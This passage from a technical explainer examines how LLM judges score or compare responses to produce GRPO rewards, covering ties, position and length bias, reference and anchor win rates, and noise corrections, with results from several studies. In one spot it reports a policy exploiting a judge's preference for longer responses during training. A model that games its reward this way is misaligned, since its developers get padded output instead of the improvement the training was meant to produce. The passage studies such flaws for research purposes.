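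Across all responses, the judge's scores and the labels had a correlation of 0.47. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the scores and 81% in the labels. The scores matched the labels much better on which prompts had received poor responses overall than on which response to a given prompt was best. GRPO also subtracts each prompt's average score, so it would learn only from the differences between responses to the same prompt, where the scores matched the labels less closely.

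Landesberg measured the practical effect by having the judge pick the best of the four responses. The measure, called recovery, is

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random pick)

The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. It gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the labels tied in only 16.1%. The judge used about 20 of the 101 available values, so rounding its scores to 20 levels could hardly have changed anything. Landesberg tried this rounding, found no change, and concluded that coarse scoring wasn't the whole problem.

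In a separate test, the same judge handled 7,000 pairs both ways. The comparison prompt allowed it to declare a tie.

| Method | Tied pairs | Correct on untied pairs | Correct, with a tie counted as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The judge gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. When it compared the responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't record. Accuracy was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. These figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to reject.

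### Four candidates instead of two

Choosing between two responses is easier than finding the best of four. On 3,741 prompts, Landesberg counted each response's wins in the available comparisons, which raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons between the four responses. A smaller experiment that ran all six gave the opposite result.

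| Judge | Four scores | All six comparisons | Four of the six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

These are recovery rates. The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the four scores and still did worse. Landesberg treats the last column as having the same token budget as scoring. But based on the average number of tokens per comparison in the full set, four comparisons would use about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens as four scores, so any difference in token budget favoured comparison.

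Both judges did slightly better with four comparisons than with six. I would expect more comparisons to help, so this suggests that chance had a large effect in samples this small. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here and 21.0% on the main benchmark, so the set-up mattered far more than the choice of method. One possible reason for the poor result is that each response takes part in only three comparisons, so win counts tie easily and a single wrong verdict between the two best responses can change the winner.

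Landesberg's closest match to a GRPO group was a pilot in which one model wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts and GPT-4.1-mini scored them. The scores tied in 69.4% of pairs and recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot didn't test comparisons, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better on such similar responses.

Improving the scores is an alternative to comparing responses. On 500 prompts, scores from GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4%, while those from Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%. Landesberg also tried averaging five scores per response. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking ties was not enough. Landesberg did not train a policy, so any effect of these methods on training is an inference.

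### A stronger judge with worse scores

A more capable judge doesn't always give more useful scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, on written descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The simulator calculates a reward for each attempt, so every pair has a known order, unlike in a subjective task. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, or ranked a whole group in one call.

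| Judge | Scoring | Comparing two | Ranking the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

The figures are the share of pairs each method ordered correctly, with a tie counted as half. Comparisons covered 823 pairs and the other methods 6,792. Flash was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite when ranking but 1.8 points less accurate when scoring. Its scores bunched near the two ends of the scale, with 731 of the 2,046 descriptions receiving a 9 and 274 receiving a 0. As a result, half of the pairs tied when it scored, compared with only 2.7% when it ranked.

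Comparison helped most when the difference between two attempts was clear, beating scoring by 10 to 15 points. When their rewards were nearly equal, every method, including comparison, was close to chance.

The judges' accuracy was modest partly because the goal they were given didn't match the simulator's reward. In 76% of the attempts that ran out of time, the lander was already standing still on both legs. The simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, but the judges' goal didn't mention engines. A reward can differ from what its designers asked for even when a formula defines success.

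### Agreement with readers of fiction

For stories, the nearest thing to a right answer is what readers prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories that people wrote for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It includes only pairs whose votes differ by at least 25% and whose winner was posted later, so the winner hadn't had more time to collect votes. It also balances the pairs so that longer stories win no more often than shorter ones.

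Ten off-the-shelf language models compared the stories in 2,480 test pairs. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and the three small open models 58% to 66% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since and may agree with the votes more often.

Fein and colleagues then trained two types of judge on 43,827 other pairs. One was a classic reward model, which scores each story alone, and the other read both stories and named the better one. The best of each type reached 78%, so comparing had no clear advantage once both types had learned from the same preferences. The trained scorer rarely ties because it outputs a continuous number, so the result fits the idea that comparison helps prompted judges largely by avoiding ties. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Fein and colleagues didn't have the off-the-shelf models score the stories.

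Training the comparing judge to explain its reasons before giving a verdict lowered its agreement to 72%. Zhang and colleagues' rubric judges also often worked better when they gave the verdict before the critique.

Agreement with Reddit votes may not carry over to the stories that a policy writes. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues had their trained scorer pick the best and worst of 64 new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Readers preferred the story it scored highest only 56.4% of the time, even though the two stories were at opposite extremes of its ranking. On five other writing benchmarks, with largely model-written text and preferences between edited drafts, the scorer was right 67% of the time on one and 47% to 54% on the rest, compared with 50% for guessing.

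### Giving a scoring judge something to compare with

A judge can also read a reference answer and still score each response separately. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, with 11 open models as judges and reference answers written by GPT-4o. They used five sets of response pairs for which people had already chosen the better response. Judges scored each response from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response counted as the judge's choice.

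| Method | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| Comparing the two | 72.3% | 79.1% |

Judges were most accurate when they compared responses with a reference answer in view. Scoring with a reference answer was slightly more accurate than comparing without one. Stronger judges gained less from the reference, with the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as scorers rising from 80.0% to 81.7%. Gunjal and colleagues also found a benefit when they trained a policy on ratings made with a reference answer in view.

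Part of the gain may come from better instructions, since the prompts with a reference answer also had more detailed ones. Shi and colleagues tested a more detailed prompt without a reference answer for comparisons, and accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.7%, so most of the improvement in comparisons came from the reference answer.

It is less clear that this would help with creative writing. Most of the test pairs concerned following instructions, and Shi and colleagues left out brainstorming and open questions, partly because they were more subjective. In the comparison prompt, they also told the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference answer, which is reasonable for a factual question but could penalise a short story for an original plot.

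### Superficial appeal and order effects

Comparison did worse than scoring on one of the five sets. That set contains 319 pairs in which the worse response looks attractive, for example because of an engaging tone or better formatting, but doesn't follow the instruction. Without a reference answer, the open models chose correctly in 61.7% of these pairs when comparing and 65.0% when scoring. With a reference answer, they were more accurate when comparing, at 74.9% against 71.7%.

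Judges also did better on the misleading pairs when they considered each response on its own before comparing the two. Shi and colleagues tested PRePair, a method by Jeong and colleagues in which the judge first lists each response's faults separately. Accuracy on these pairs rose to 71.5%, compared with 60.1% when the judge was only asked to reason before its verdict. But PRePair lowered accuracy on three of the other four sets.

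Landesberg cites *The Comparative Trap* (2025), by Jeong and colleagues, as evidence that comparison can amplify a judge's biases. A plausible explanation is that comparison is sensitive to small differences of every kind. If a judge slightly favours longer responses, that preference may be too small to change a response's score on a coarse scale, but it can decide every comparison between two equally good responses.

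Scoring doesn't remove such biases. When Fein and colleagues trained a scorer on story pairs without balancing them for length, it strongly favored the longer story in most cases.

Comparison also introduces position bias, which separate scoring can't have, because one response has to come first. Yu had the judges rank the same landings presented in two orders, and the consistency between the two rankings was 0.87 for Flash and 0.74 for Flash-Lite. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge picks whichever response comes first, each response wins once and the average is a tie. This removes the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of calls and brings back some of the ties that comparison was meant to avoid.

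Randomizing the order of the responses takes less compute. Yu proved that if the order doesn't depend on the responses, position bias adds noise to the update but doesn't change its expected direction. It also did little harm in training runs on the simulated lander. But the proof is about averages, and a rollout judged only once still gets the full effect of an unlucky position.

Neither remedy corrects a judge's preference for qualities of the response itself, such as length, a confident tone or neat formatting. A judge with such a preference will choose the same response in both orders, so its verdicts will look consistent.

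## What happens when the reward is one comparison with one reference response?

Direct comparisons often reveal differences between responses that a judge's scores don't, but GRPO needs a number for each rollout. The method that takes the fewest judge calls compares each rollout with a single reference response for its prompt, so a group of eight rollouts takes eight calls. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 for a tie if ties are allowed.

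### The noise in a single verdict

Let p be the chance that a rollout beats the reference. Its win/lose reward r then has mean p. Since r is always 0 or 1, r² equals r, so the mean of r² is also p and the variance is

Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is largest when the win probability p is 0.5, where the standard deviation is 0.5, half the reward scale. It shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, but nearly every rollout then gets the same verdict. Allowing ties, scored as 0.5, reduces the noise. If m is the mean reward and t is the chance of a tie, the variance is m(1 − m) − t/4. A rollout that wins 30% of the time, ties 40% and loses 30% therefore has a standard deviation of 0.39.

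With win/lose rewards and independent verdicts, the chance of a uniform group is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_G + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_G)

The first product is the chance that all G rollouts win, and the second is the chance that they all lose. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is optimistic because they all share a judge and a reference. If the judge overrates that reference, every rollout is more likely to lose, and groups in which every rollout gets the same result become more common than the formula predicts.

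### Four stories against two references

The table compares the four stories from the earlier example with two references, using the Bradley–Terry model. One reference is far better than the stories, with a quality of 3.0, and the other has a quality of 0.4, the average of the four stories. Each story's latent quality is in brackets.

| Outcome | Reference of quality 3.0 | Reference of quality 0.4 |
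|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) wins | 10.9% | 62.2% |
| B (0.5) wins | 7.6% | 52.5% |
| C (0.4) wins | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| D (−0.2) wins | 3.9% | 35.4% |
| All four lose | 73.6% | 5.8% |
| All four win | under 0.01% | 5.8% |

In about 74% of groups, all four stories lose to the strong reference, so the policy learns nothing from the reward. In another 24%, exactly one story wins and gets an advantage of +1.73. That story is A, the best, 38% of the time and D, the worst, 13% of the time.

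Against the average reference, only about 12% of groups are uniform. But each reward now has a standard deviation between 0.48 and 0.50, while the mean rewards of A and D differ by only 0.27. A wins and D loses in 40% of groups, the opposite happens in 13%, and the two get the same reward in the rest. Against the strong reference, the first two figures are 10.5% and 3.5%. The two stories get different rewards less often, but when they do, the right order is still three times as common as the wrong one, because the reference's quality cancels out of this ratio under the Bradley–Terry model.

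Larger groups help much more when the reference is well matched. With two stories of each quality, the share of uniform groups falls from 12% to 0.7% against the average reference, but only from 74% to 54% against the strong one. Developers can add references of different strengths or take the reference from the policy's own group. They can also keep the single reference and ask the judge for more than a verdict.

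### QUEST's finer scale

Xie and colleagues took this last route in QUEST, after their three-step rubric had put about half of the scores near 1 and win/tie/lose verdicts had been almost all losses. In the final design, the judge reads the policy's report alongside a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores both from 0 to 10 on every item of a rubric. The rubric covers instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, with items specific to each task. Weighting the item scores gives each report a total J between 0 and 1, and the policy's report then receives

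score = J(report) / (J(report) + J(reference))

A report as good as the reference scores 0.5. For training, Xie and colleagues convert the score into one of five rewards.

| Score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

Suppose the reference has a total of 0.80. A win/lose reward would give 0 to reports with totals of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.76, while this scale gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But the scale only distinguishes between reports that are somewhat worse than the reference. Every total below about 0.59 gets 0 and every total of 0.80 or more gets 1, so the reward would saturate once the policy regularly matched the reference.

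Xie and colleagues chose steps to make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations in the score, although a fluctuation that crosses a boundary still changes the reward by 0.25. They then reduce the reward by up to a quarter if the cited web pages don't support the report's claims. Reports on the same step can therefore get different rewards, unless the reward for that step is 0.

They trained the policy with groups of eight on 269 open-ended tasks and 864 tasks with checkable requirements, using a 4-billion-parameter judge. This stage substantially improved report writing. The finished 35-billion-parameter model scored 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing, against 47.0% for OpenAI's research agent. Annotators also ranked reports from four systems without knowing which system wrote them. QUEST had an average rank of 2.29, behind newer versions of the OpenAI and Google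 agents at 1.83 and 2.09. Tongyi DeepResearch, the open model whose search sessions QUEST had imitated earlier in training, was far behind at 3.79.

These results don't show how much the five-step scale contributed, because Xie and colleagues don't report a training run that changed only the reward scale. They credit the reference report with preventing inflated scores, but their new design also replaced a three-step scale with a 0-to-10 scale.

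They tested how much the rankings depend on the judge by replacing the original judge with GPT-OSS-20B on 45 tasks with three reports each. The two judges ranked the reports identically on 28 tasks, and across all tasks they agreed on the order of 84% of pairs. Most disagreements were over reports with close scores. Rollouts from one policy are often close in quality, so these disagreements matter more in training than the 84% figure suggests.

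### Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict

The judge's confidence, which Jiang and colleagues used to break ties between rubric scores, can also turn a comparison into a finer reward. If the rollout is response A, its reward can be the probability that the judge writes "A" rather than "B":

r = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same formula for yes/no questions and describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of this probability. Using the probability requires no extra judge calls and makes exact ties rare.

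This works poorly when the judge reasons in writing before its verdict. By then, the judge has usually written which response is better, so the verdict token, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) puts it, "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". The token's probability is then close to 0 or 1 even if the judge would reach the opposite conclusion on a second attempt. It measures how sure the judge is given the reasoning it has just written, not how much that reasoning varies between attempts. To account for that variation, developers can sample the reasoning several times and average the verdicts. Averaging four independent samples halves the standard deviation but takes four times as much compute.

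Wang and colleagues found signs of this problem in training. They trained a classic reward model and a comparing judge from the same 3-billion-parameter language model, using the same preferences. The comparing judge was much better at ranking pairs of responses, but its advantage largely disappeared when they used its verdict probabilities as rewards. Replacing the probabilities with rewards derived from rankings raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Ranking also required more comparisons, so the gain may not come only from avoiding the collapsed probabilities.

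Developers can instead have the judge answer without reasoning, but its verdict can then depend on which response comes first. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges would not have started their answer with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for two other judges. When the researchers read a verdict from the first token anyway, it mostly favoured the first response. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the responses reversed the outcome 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full answer. If the rollout always comes first, such a judge will favour nearly every rollout, whatever its quality.

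Reasoning can also make verdicts more consistent. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a verifier that judged answers without reasoning first and sometimes gave different verdicts on equivalent ones, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288. A version that reasoned first was consistent. This evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, and the developers used a different reward method for non-verifiable problems.

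### What wrong verdicts do to training

Random errors don't simply average out over a long training run. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that each response truly passes or fails and that the judge sometimes flips the result. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a failing response receives a pass and ρ⁻ the chance that a passing response receives a fail. The difference in average reward between passing and failing responses then shrinks from 1 to

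1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the reward-driven part of the update shrinks by the same factor. In GRPO, it is also multiplied by the ratio of the true standard deviation to the observed one, so noise weakens the update most when nearly all responses truly fail or nearly all truly pass. With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, the GRPO update keeps about 50% of its strength if half of the responses truly pass, 35% if a tenth do and 31% if nine tenths do.

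The average update still points in the right direction as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1, but the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point doesn't shrink. Mroueh showed that, with correct pass/fail rewards, repeated GRPO updates settle at a higher pass rate than the starting model's. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noisy rewards lower this final pass rate, though it stays above the starting model's.

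Their correction replaces each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

In the example, a pass becomes 1.6 and a fail becomes −0.4, and the average over many verdicts equals the true reward. This correction is enough for Dr. GRPO. It has no effect on GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it out. The corrected version of GRPO therefore also divides by an estimate of the true standard deviation, which it finds by subtracting the variance that the flips add.

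When these error rates were applied artificially to school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 65.9% accuracy without the correction and 70.6% with it. It reached 74.3% with noiseless rewards. With real reward models instead of artificial noise, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points in code under Dr. GRPO.

The evidence for GRPO itself is weaker. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with the other. But the reward replacement alone, which should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in one case and raised it by 0.8 in the other. Differences of a few points may therefore come from variation between runs.

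El Mansouri and colleagues did not test the correction on subjective tasks, where it would be hard to apply. They estimated the error rates from responses with known labels, but there is no definitive label for whether one story is better than another. They also used one pair of error rates for all prompts, while a judge comparing stories makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. Against the reference of quality 0.4, for example, story A wrongly loses 38% of the time and story B 47%. The correction also can't help when every response in a group gets the same reward, because the corrected rewards are still equal.

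### Comparison with ratings and rubrics

In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained policies with three different rewards as baselines for their method. They used 7,500 chat prompts, groups of eight rollouts and the same large Qwen3 judge throughout, and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. The first reward was a plain rating from 1 to 10, and the second was a rating on the same scale guided by a rubric for each prompt. For the third, the judge compared each rollout with a GPT-4o response and returned a win or a loss. The averages below cover six scores from chat, instruction-following and writing benchmarks.

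| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen-3-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, creative writing | Qwen-3-8B, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Plain rating | 35.8 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Rating with a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| One comparison | 39.9 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 68.1 |

On average, the single comparison did about as well as the rubric and four points better than the plain rating. But on creative writing, the most subjective benchmark, it came last with both models. It did best on AlpacaEval with Llama, where it scored 43.2% after adjusting for length, against 36.1% for the rubric. AlpacaEval also compares each response with one reference, so the training may have suited the test. But Arena-Hard also reports win rates, and the rubric did better there with Llama.

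Two details may have put the comparison at a disadvantage. The judge had to choose a winner, so it could not declare a tie when the responses were close. Its instructions also called the GPT-4o response a "high-quality reference answer", which could make losses more common. The study did not test a weaker reference or a win rate against several references.

Their own method, GOLF, deals directly with groups in which every rollout loses. It prompts the policy with its failed attempts and the judge's written criticisms to generate new attempts. If a new attempt beats the reference, it replaces one of the failures, so the rollouts in the group no longer all have the same reward. This cut the frequency of all-loss groups by 32%. GOLF raised Qwen's average to 69.3 and improved Llama's by more, but it also trained the models to revise their answers, which the baselines did not.

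### Single references in production models

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) used this kind of reward at scale for tasks without a known answer, including creative writing. Each response received −1, 0 or 1 for being worse than, similar to or better than a reference. Under GRPO, this gives the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. To choose the references, the team generated candidates with several models, checked their quality and ran a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records.

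Their judge preferred longer responses even when shorter ones were better. More varied training data and adversarial examples often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this preference. They therefore tracked response length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever responses grew longer without improving.

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that reasons about a response and a fixed reference, then outputs a confidence score, which a Bradley–Terry formula turns into a win rate. This win rate is the estimated chance of beating that one reference, not a share of wins over several. StepFun trained the judge on preference pairs with much the same objective as a classic reward model, so the score doesn't have to come from the probability of a written verdict. The judge lowers its confidence in overly long responses, and responses with fabricated citations or overconfident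 claims get a reward of 0.

Step 3.5 Flash also learns with a critic instead of group-relative advantages, so equal rewards within a group don't automatically give zero advantages. But if every response to a prompt kept losing, the critic would learn to predict the low reward and the advantages would still shrink towards zero.

For research reports, StepFun uses a rubric instead of a comparison. Its judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, as in QUEST's first attempt. StepFun found that "partially satisfied" marks often didn't match experts' preferences and converted the three marks into pass or fail, which it says made training converge faster. QUEST moved to a finer scale for the same kind of task, and neither team reports testing the other's solution.

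## How does a win rate against a fixed set of responses work as a reward?

A single reference response separates rollouts well only while its quality is close to theirs. All four stories lost to the strong reference in 74% of groups, and if a policy improves well beyond its reference, its rollouts all win. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing each rollout with several fixed references of different quality, called anchors, and using the share it beats as the reward.

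### The algorithm

1. Before training, developers collect n responses to each prompt and store them as anchors.
2. In each training step, the policy samples a group of m rollouts.
3. The judge compares every rollout with every anchor, which takes m × n comparisons. To limit position bias, developers randomise which response comes first or run each comparison in both orders.
4. Each rollout's reward is its number of wins divided by n, with a tie counted as half a win.
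5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages in the usual way.

Some developers use the number of wins instead of the share, which makes no difference under GRPO unless they add another reward.

With win/lose verdicts, the reward has n + 1 levels, so four anchors give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Allowing ties raises this to 2n + 1. If pₖ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rollout of quality q beats anchor k, the rollout's expected reward is the average of these probabilities:

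R(q) = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

Each verdict has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ). If the verdicts are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the number of wins by n divides the variance by n²:

Var = (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n²

Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n). This limit is 0.5 for one anchor, 0.25 for four, 0.18 for eight and 0.125 for sixteen.

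### Four stories against four anchors

Suppose we compare each of the four stories from the earlier examples with anchors of quality −1, 0, 1 and 2. The middle columns show each story's chance of beating each anchor.

| Story (quality) | Anchor −1 | Anchor 0 | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 87% | 71% | 48% | 25% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
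| B (0.5) | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| C (0.4) | 80% | 60% | 35% | 17% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| D (−0.2) | 69% | 45% | 23% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.21 |

If the policy could learn from the expected rewards, the advantages would be within 0.01 of those computed from latent quality. But it learns from one noisy pass, and the noise is slightly larger than even the 0.21 gap between the best and worst stories.

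One pass through the reference set still does better than one comparison. Story A scores higher than story D in 61% of groups, the same in 25% and lower in 13%. With the single reference of quality 0.4, it scored higher in 40%, the same in 46% and lower in 13%, so the extra references mostly turn ties into correct orderings. The share of uniform groups falls from 12% to just under 4%.

The four anchors also take four times as many judge calls. If the judge instead compared each story four times with the reference of quality 0.4 and the verdicts were averaged, A would score higher than D in 67% of groups. This is slightly more often than with four anchors, because anchors far from the group's quality separate its members less well. So reducing noise is not, on its own, a reason to prefer several anchors to repeated comparisons with one well-matched reference.

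The better reason to use several references is that developers don't know in advance which one will match the policy's level, and the match changes as the policy improves. If all four stories improve by 2, the expected gap between A and D falls from 0.27 to 0.12 with the single reference, but only from 0.21 to 0.14 with the four references. Repeated readings also can't correct a judge's consistent error about a single reference.

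### Why all rollouts should meet the same anchors

Suppose each story were instead compared with one anchor chosen at random. If C were compared with the weakest anchor and A with the strongest, C would win 80% of the time and A only 25%, although A is the better story. The reward would depend partly on which anchor was chosen.

When all rollouts are compared with the same anchor, one that is hard to beat or that the judge overrates lowers every rollout's reward. GRPO removes most of this effect by subtracting the group mean. In the example, the difference between the rewards of A and D has a variance of 0.48 when each story is compared with its own randomly drawn anchor and 0.37 when they share one, while the expected difference is the same.

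Win rates can be compared fairly only between rollouts for the same prompt, because each prompt has its own reference responses. If those responses are random samples from one model, the win rate estimates where a rollout would rank among that model's responses to the prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) defines a calibrated reward in this way and proves that it preserves the order of responses.

### What repeated votes can fix

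Developers can reduce the noise by having the judge repeat each comparison. Averaging eight independent votes divides the standard deviation by √8, which lowers it from about 0.22 to 0.08. The gap between A and D is then nearly three times the noise in either reward. Stories B and C differ by only 0.02 in expected reward, so reducing the noise to the size of that gap would take about 130 votes per comparison.

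This calculation assumes that the reward is the average of the votes. Taking the majority verdict instead counts 8–0 and 5–3 results as one win each. With eight votes, and a 4–4 split counted as a win for the rollout, the majority rule leaves noise of about 0.16 in each reward. It also widens the expected gap between A and D to 0.27, but not enough to make up for the extra noise. Divided by the noise in the difference between the two rewards, the gap is 0.7 with one vote, 1.2 with the majority of eight and 1.9 with their average.

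With unlimited votes, the majority rule would become as coarse as a rubric. Stories A, B and C would each beat the two weaker anchors and lose to the two stronger ones, for a reward of 0.5, while D would beat only the weakest and get 0.25. The advantages would be +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, the same as with the five-item rubric. If the votes were averaged instead, the rewards would approach 0.58, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.37, because averaging keeps the information about how far ahead a response is, which the majority rule discards.

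Votes help less if the judge repeats its errors. If any two votes on the same comparison have a correlation of ρ, averaging V votes multiplies the variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/V

With ρ = 0.5, eight votes reduce the noise only to about 0.16, and adding more votes can't bring it below 0.15. Voting doesn't reduce the noise at all if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

Additional anchors can average out errors that are specific to one pairing of rollout and anchor. They don't help when the judge prefers some feature of the rollout, such as its length, because that preference raises the rollout's chance of winning against every anchor.

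### The RRC experiment

The fullest test of this reward is Ranking-Based Reward Construction (RRC), from August 2026. Wang and colleagues trained judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 40,500 human preferences, using the annotators' written feedback as examples of reasoning. They fine-tuned their main policy, Llama-3.1-8B, on 6,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts, using eight rollouts per group. A fixed reference policy supplied eight anchor responses for each prompt. The judge saw the two responses in each comparison in random order.

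The paper compared four rewards: the score from a classic reward model trained on the same preferences, the judge's probability of preferring the rollout to the current policy's most likely response, the number of wins against the other rollouts in the group, and the number of wins against the anchors. In the versions that used voting, the judge made each comparison eight times and the majority decided. A 4–4 split against an anchor counted as a win for the rollout.

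The table shows results with the 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before it answers. The first three benchmarks test chat, and the last two test knowledge and mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Classic reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
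| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Anchors added 3.6 points to the token-probability result on AlpacaEval 2, and voting added another 1.9. On WildBench, anchors without voting added nearly ten points. WildBench scores each response on its own, so the improvement isn't limited to tests that resemble the training reward.

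Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Even without that variation, a win rate near 40% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the 0.7-point difference between anchors and wins within the group could easily be chance. The advantage of anchors over token probabilities is more convincing, because it appeared on AlpacaEval 2 in all six settings tested, covering two Llama judges, a Qwen2.5-7B policy, and policies with and without reasoning. Voting helped less consistently, and it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result from 35.2% to 34.8% with the larger judge and a policy that didn't reason first.

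Counting wins also takes more judge calls than reading one probability, so Wang and colleagues gave the token-probability method the same number of calls, using the smaller judge. Taking a majority vote over the repeated verdicts raised its AlpacaEval 2 result from 31.4% to 32.8%, while averaging their probabilities lowered it to 30.1%. Counting wins against anchors reached 35.8%, so the extra judge calls account for only part of the gain.

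The rest is still unexplained. The token-probability method used one reference that changed with the policy, while the anchor method used eight that stayed fixed. A run with many votes against one fixed reference would show whether the number of references matters or only their stability.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors, with groups of eight and sixteen rollouts. Results improved with more anchors at first, with substantial gains from just eight to sixteen, but levelled off or fell slightly at 256. Wang and colleagues suggest that large sets contain many similar responses, which could explain the plateau but not the decline, which may be chance. The noise formula also predicts diminishing returns, because extra anchors average out the judge's random errors but not its repeated ones, which soon matter more. With 256 anchors, a group of eight rollouts would need 2,048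 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues multiply the number of wins by 0.1. In their tests of the within-group version, performance declined once this factor exceeded 1. They attribute this to amplified noise, but GRPO cancels the factor when wins are the only reward. Their reasoning policy also receives 1 for using the required format. At 0.1 per win, beating all eight anchors adds only 0.8, so correct format always counts for more than winning. A larger factor reverses this, which may explain the decline.

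The RRC experiments did not include a policy trained on rubric scores. Wang and colleagues trained a judge to label single responses, and 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, but they report no policy trained on those probabilities. The results therefore favour counting wins over using token probabilities or a classic reward model, but they don't compare it with a well-designed rubric.

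### Do win counts reflect the size of quality differences?

Wang and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for the method. The first concerns their requirement that the gap between two rewards be proportional to the gap in quality. They correctly prove that if the reward for a prompt is a positive multiple of quality plus a constant, GRPO produces the same advantages as it would from quality itself. They then argue that win counts meet the requirement because a much better response beats more anchors.

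That shows only that the reward rises with quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its slope is

(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

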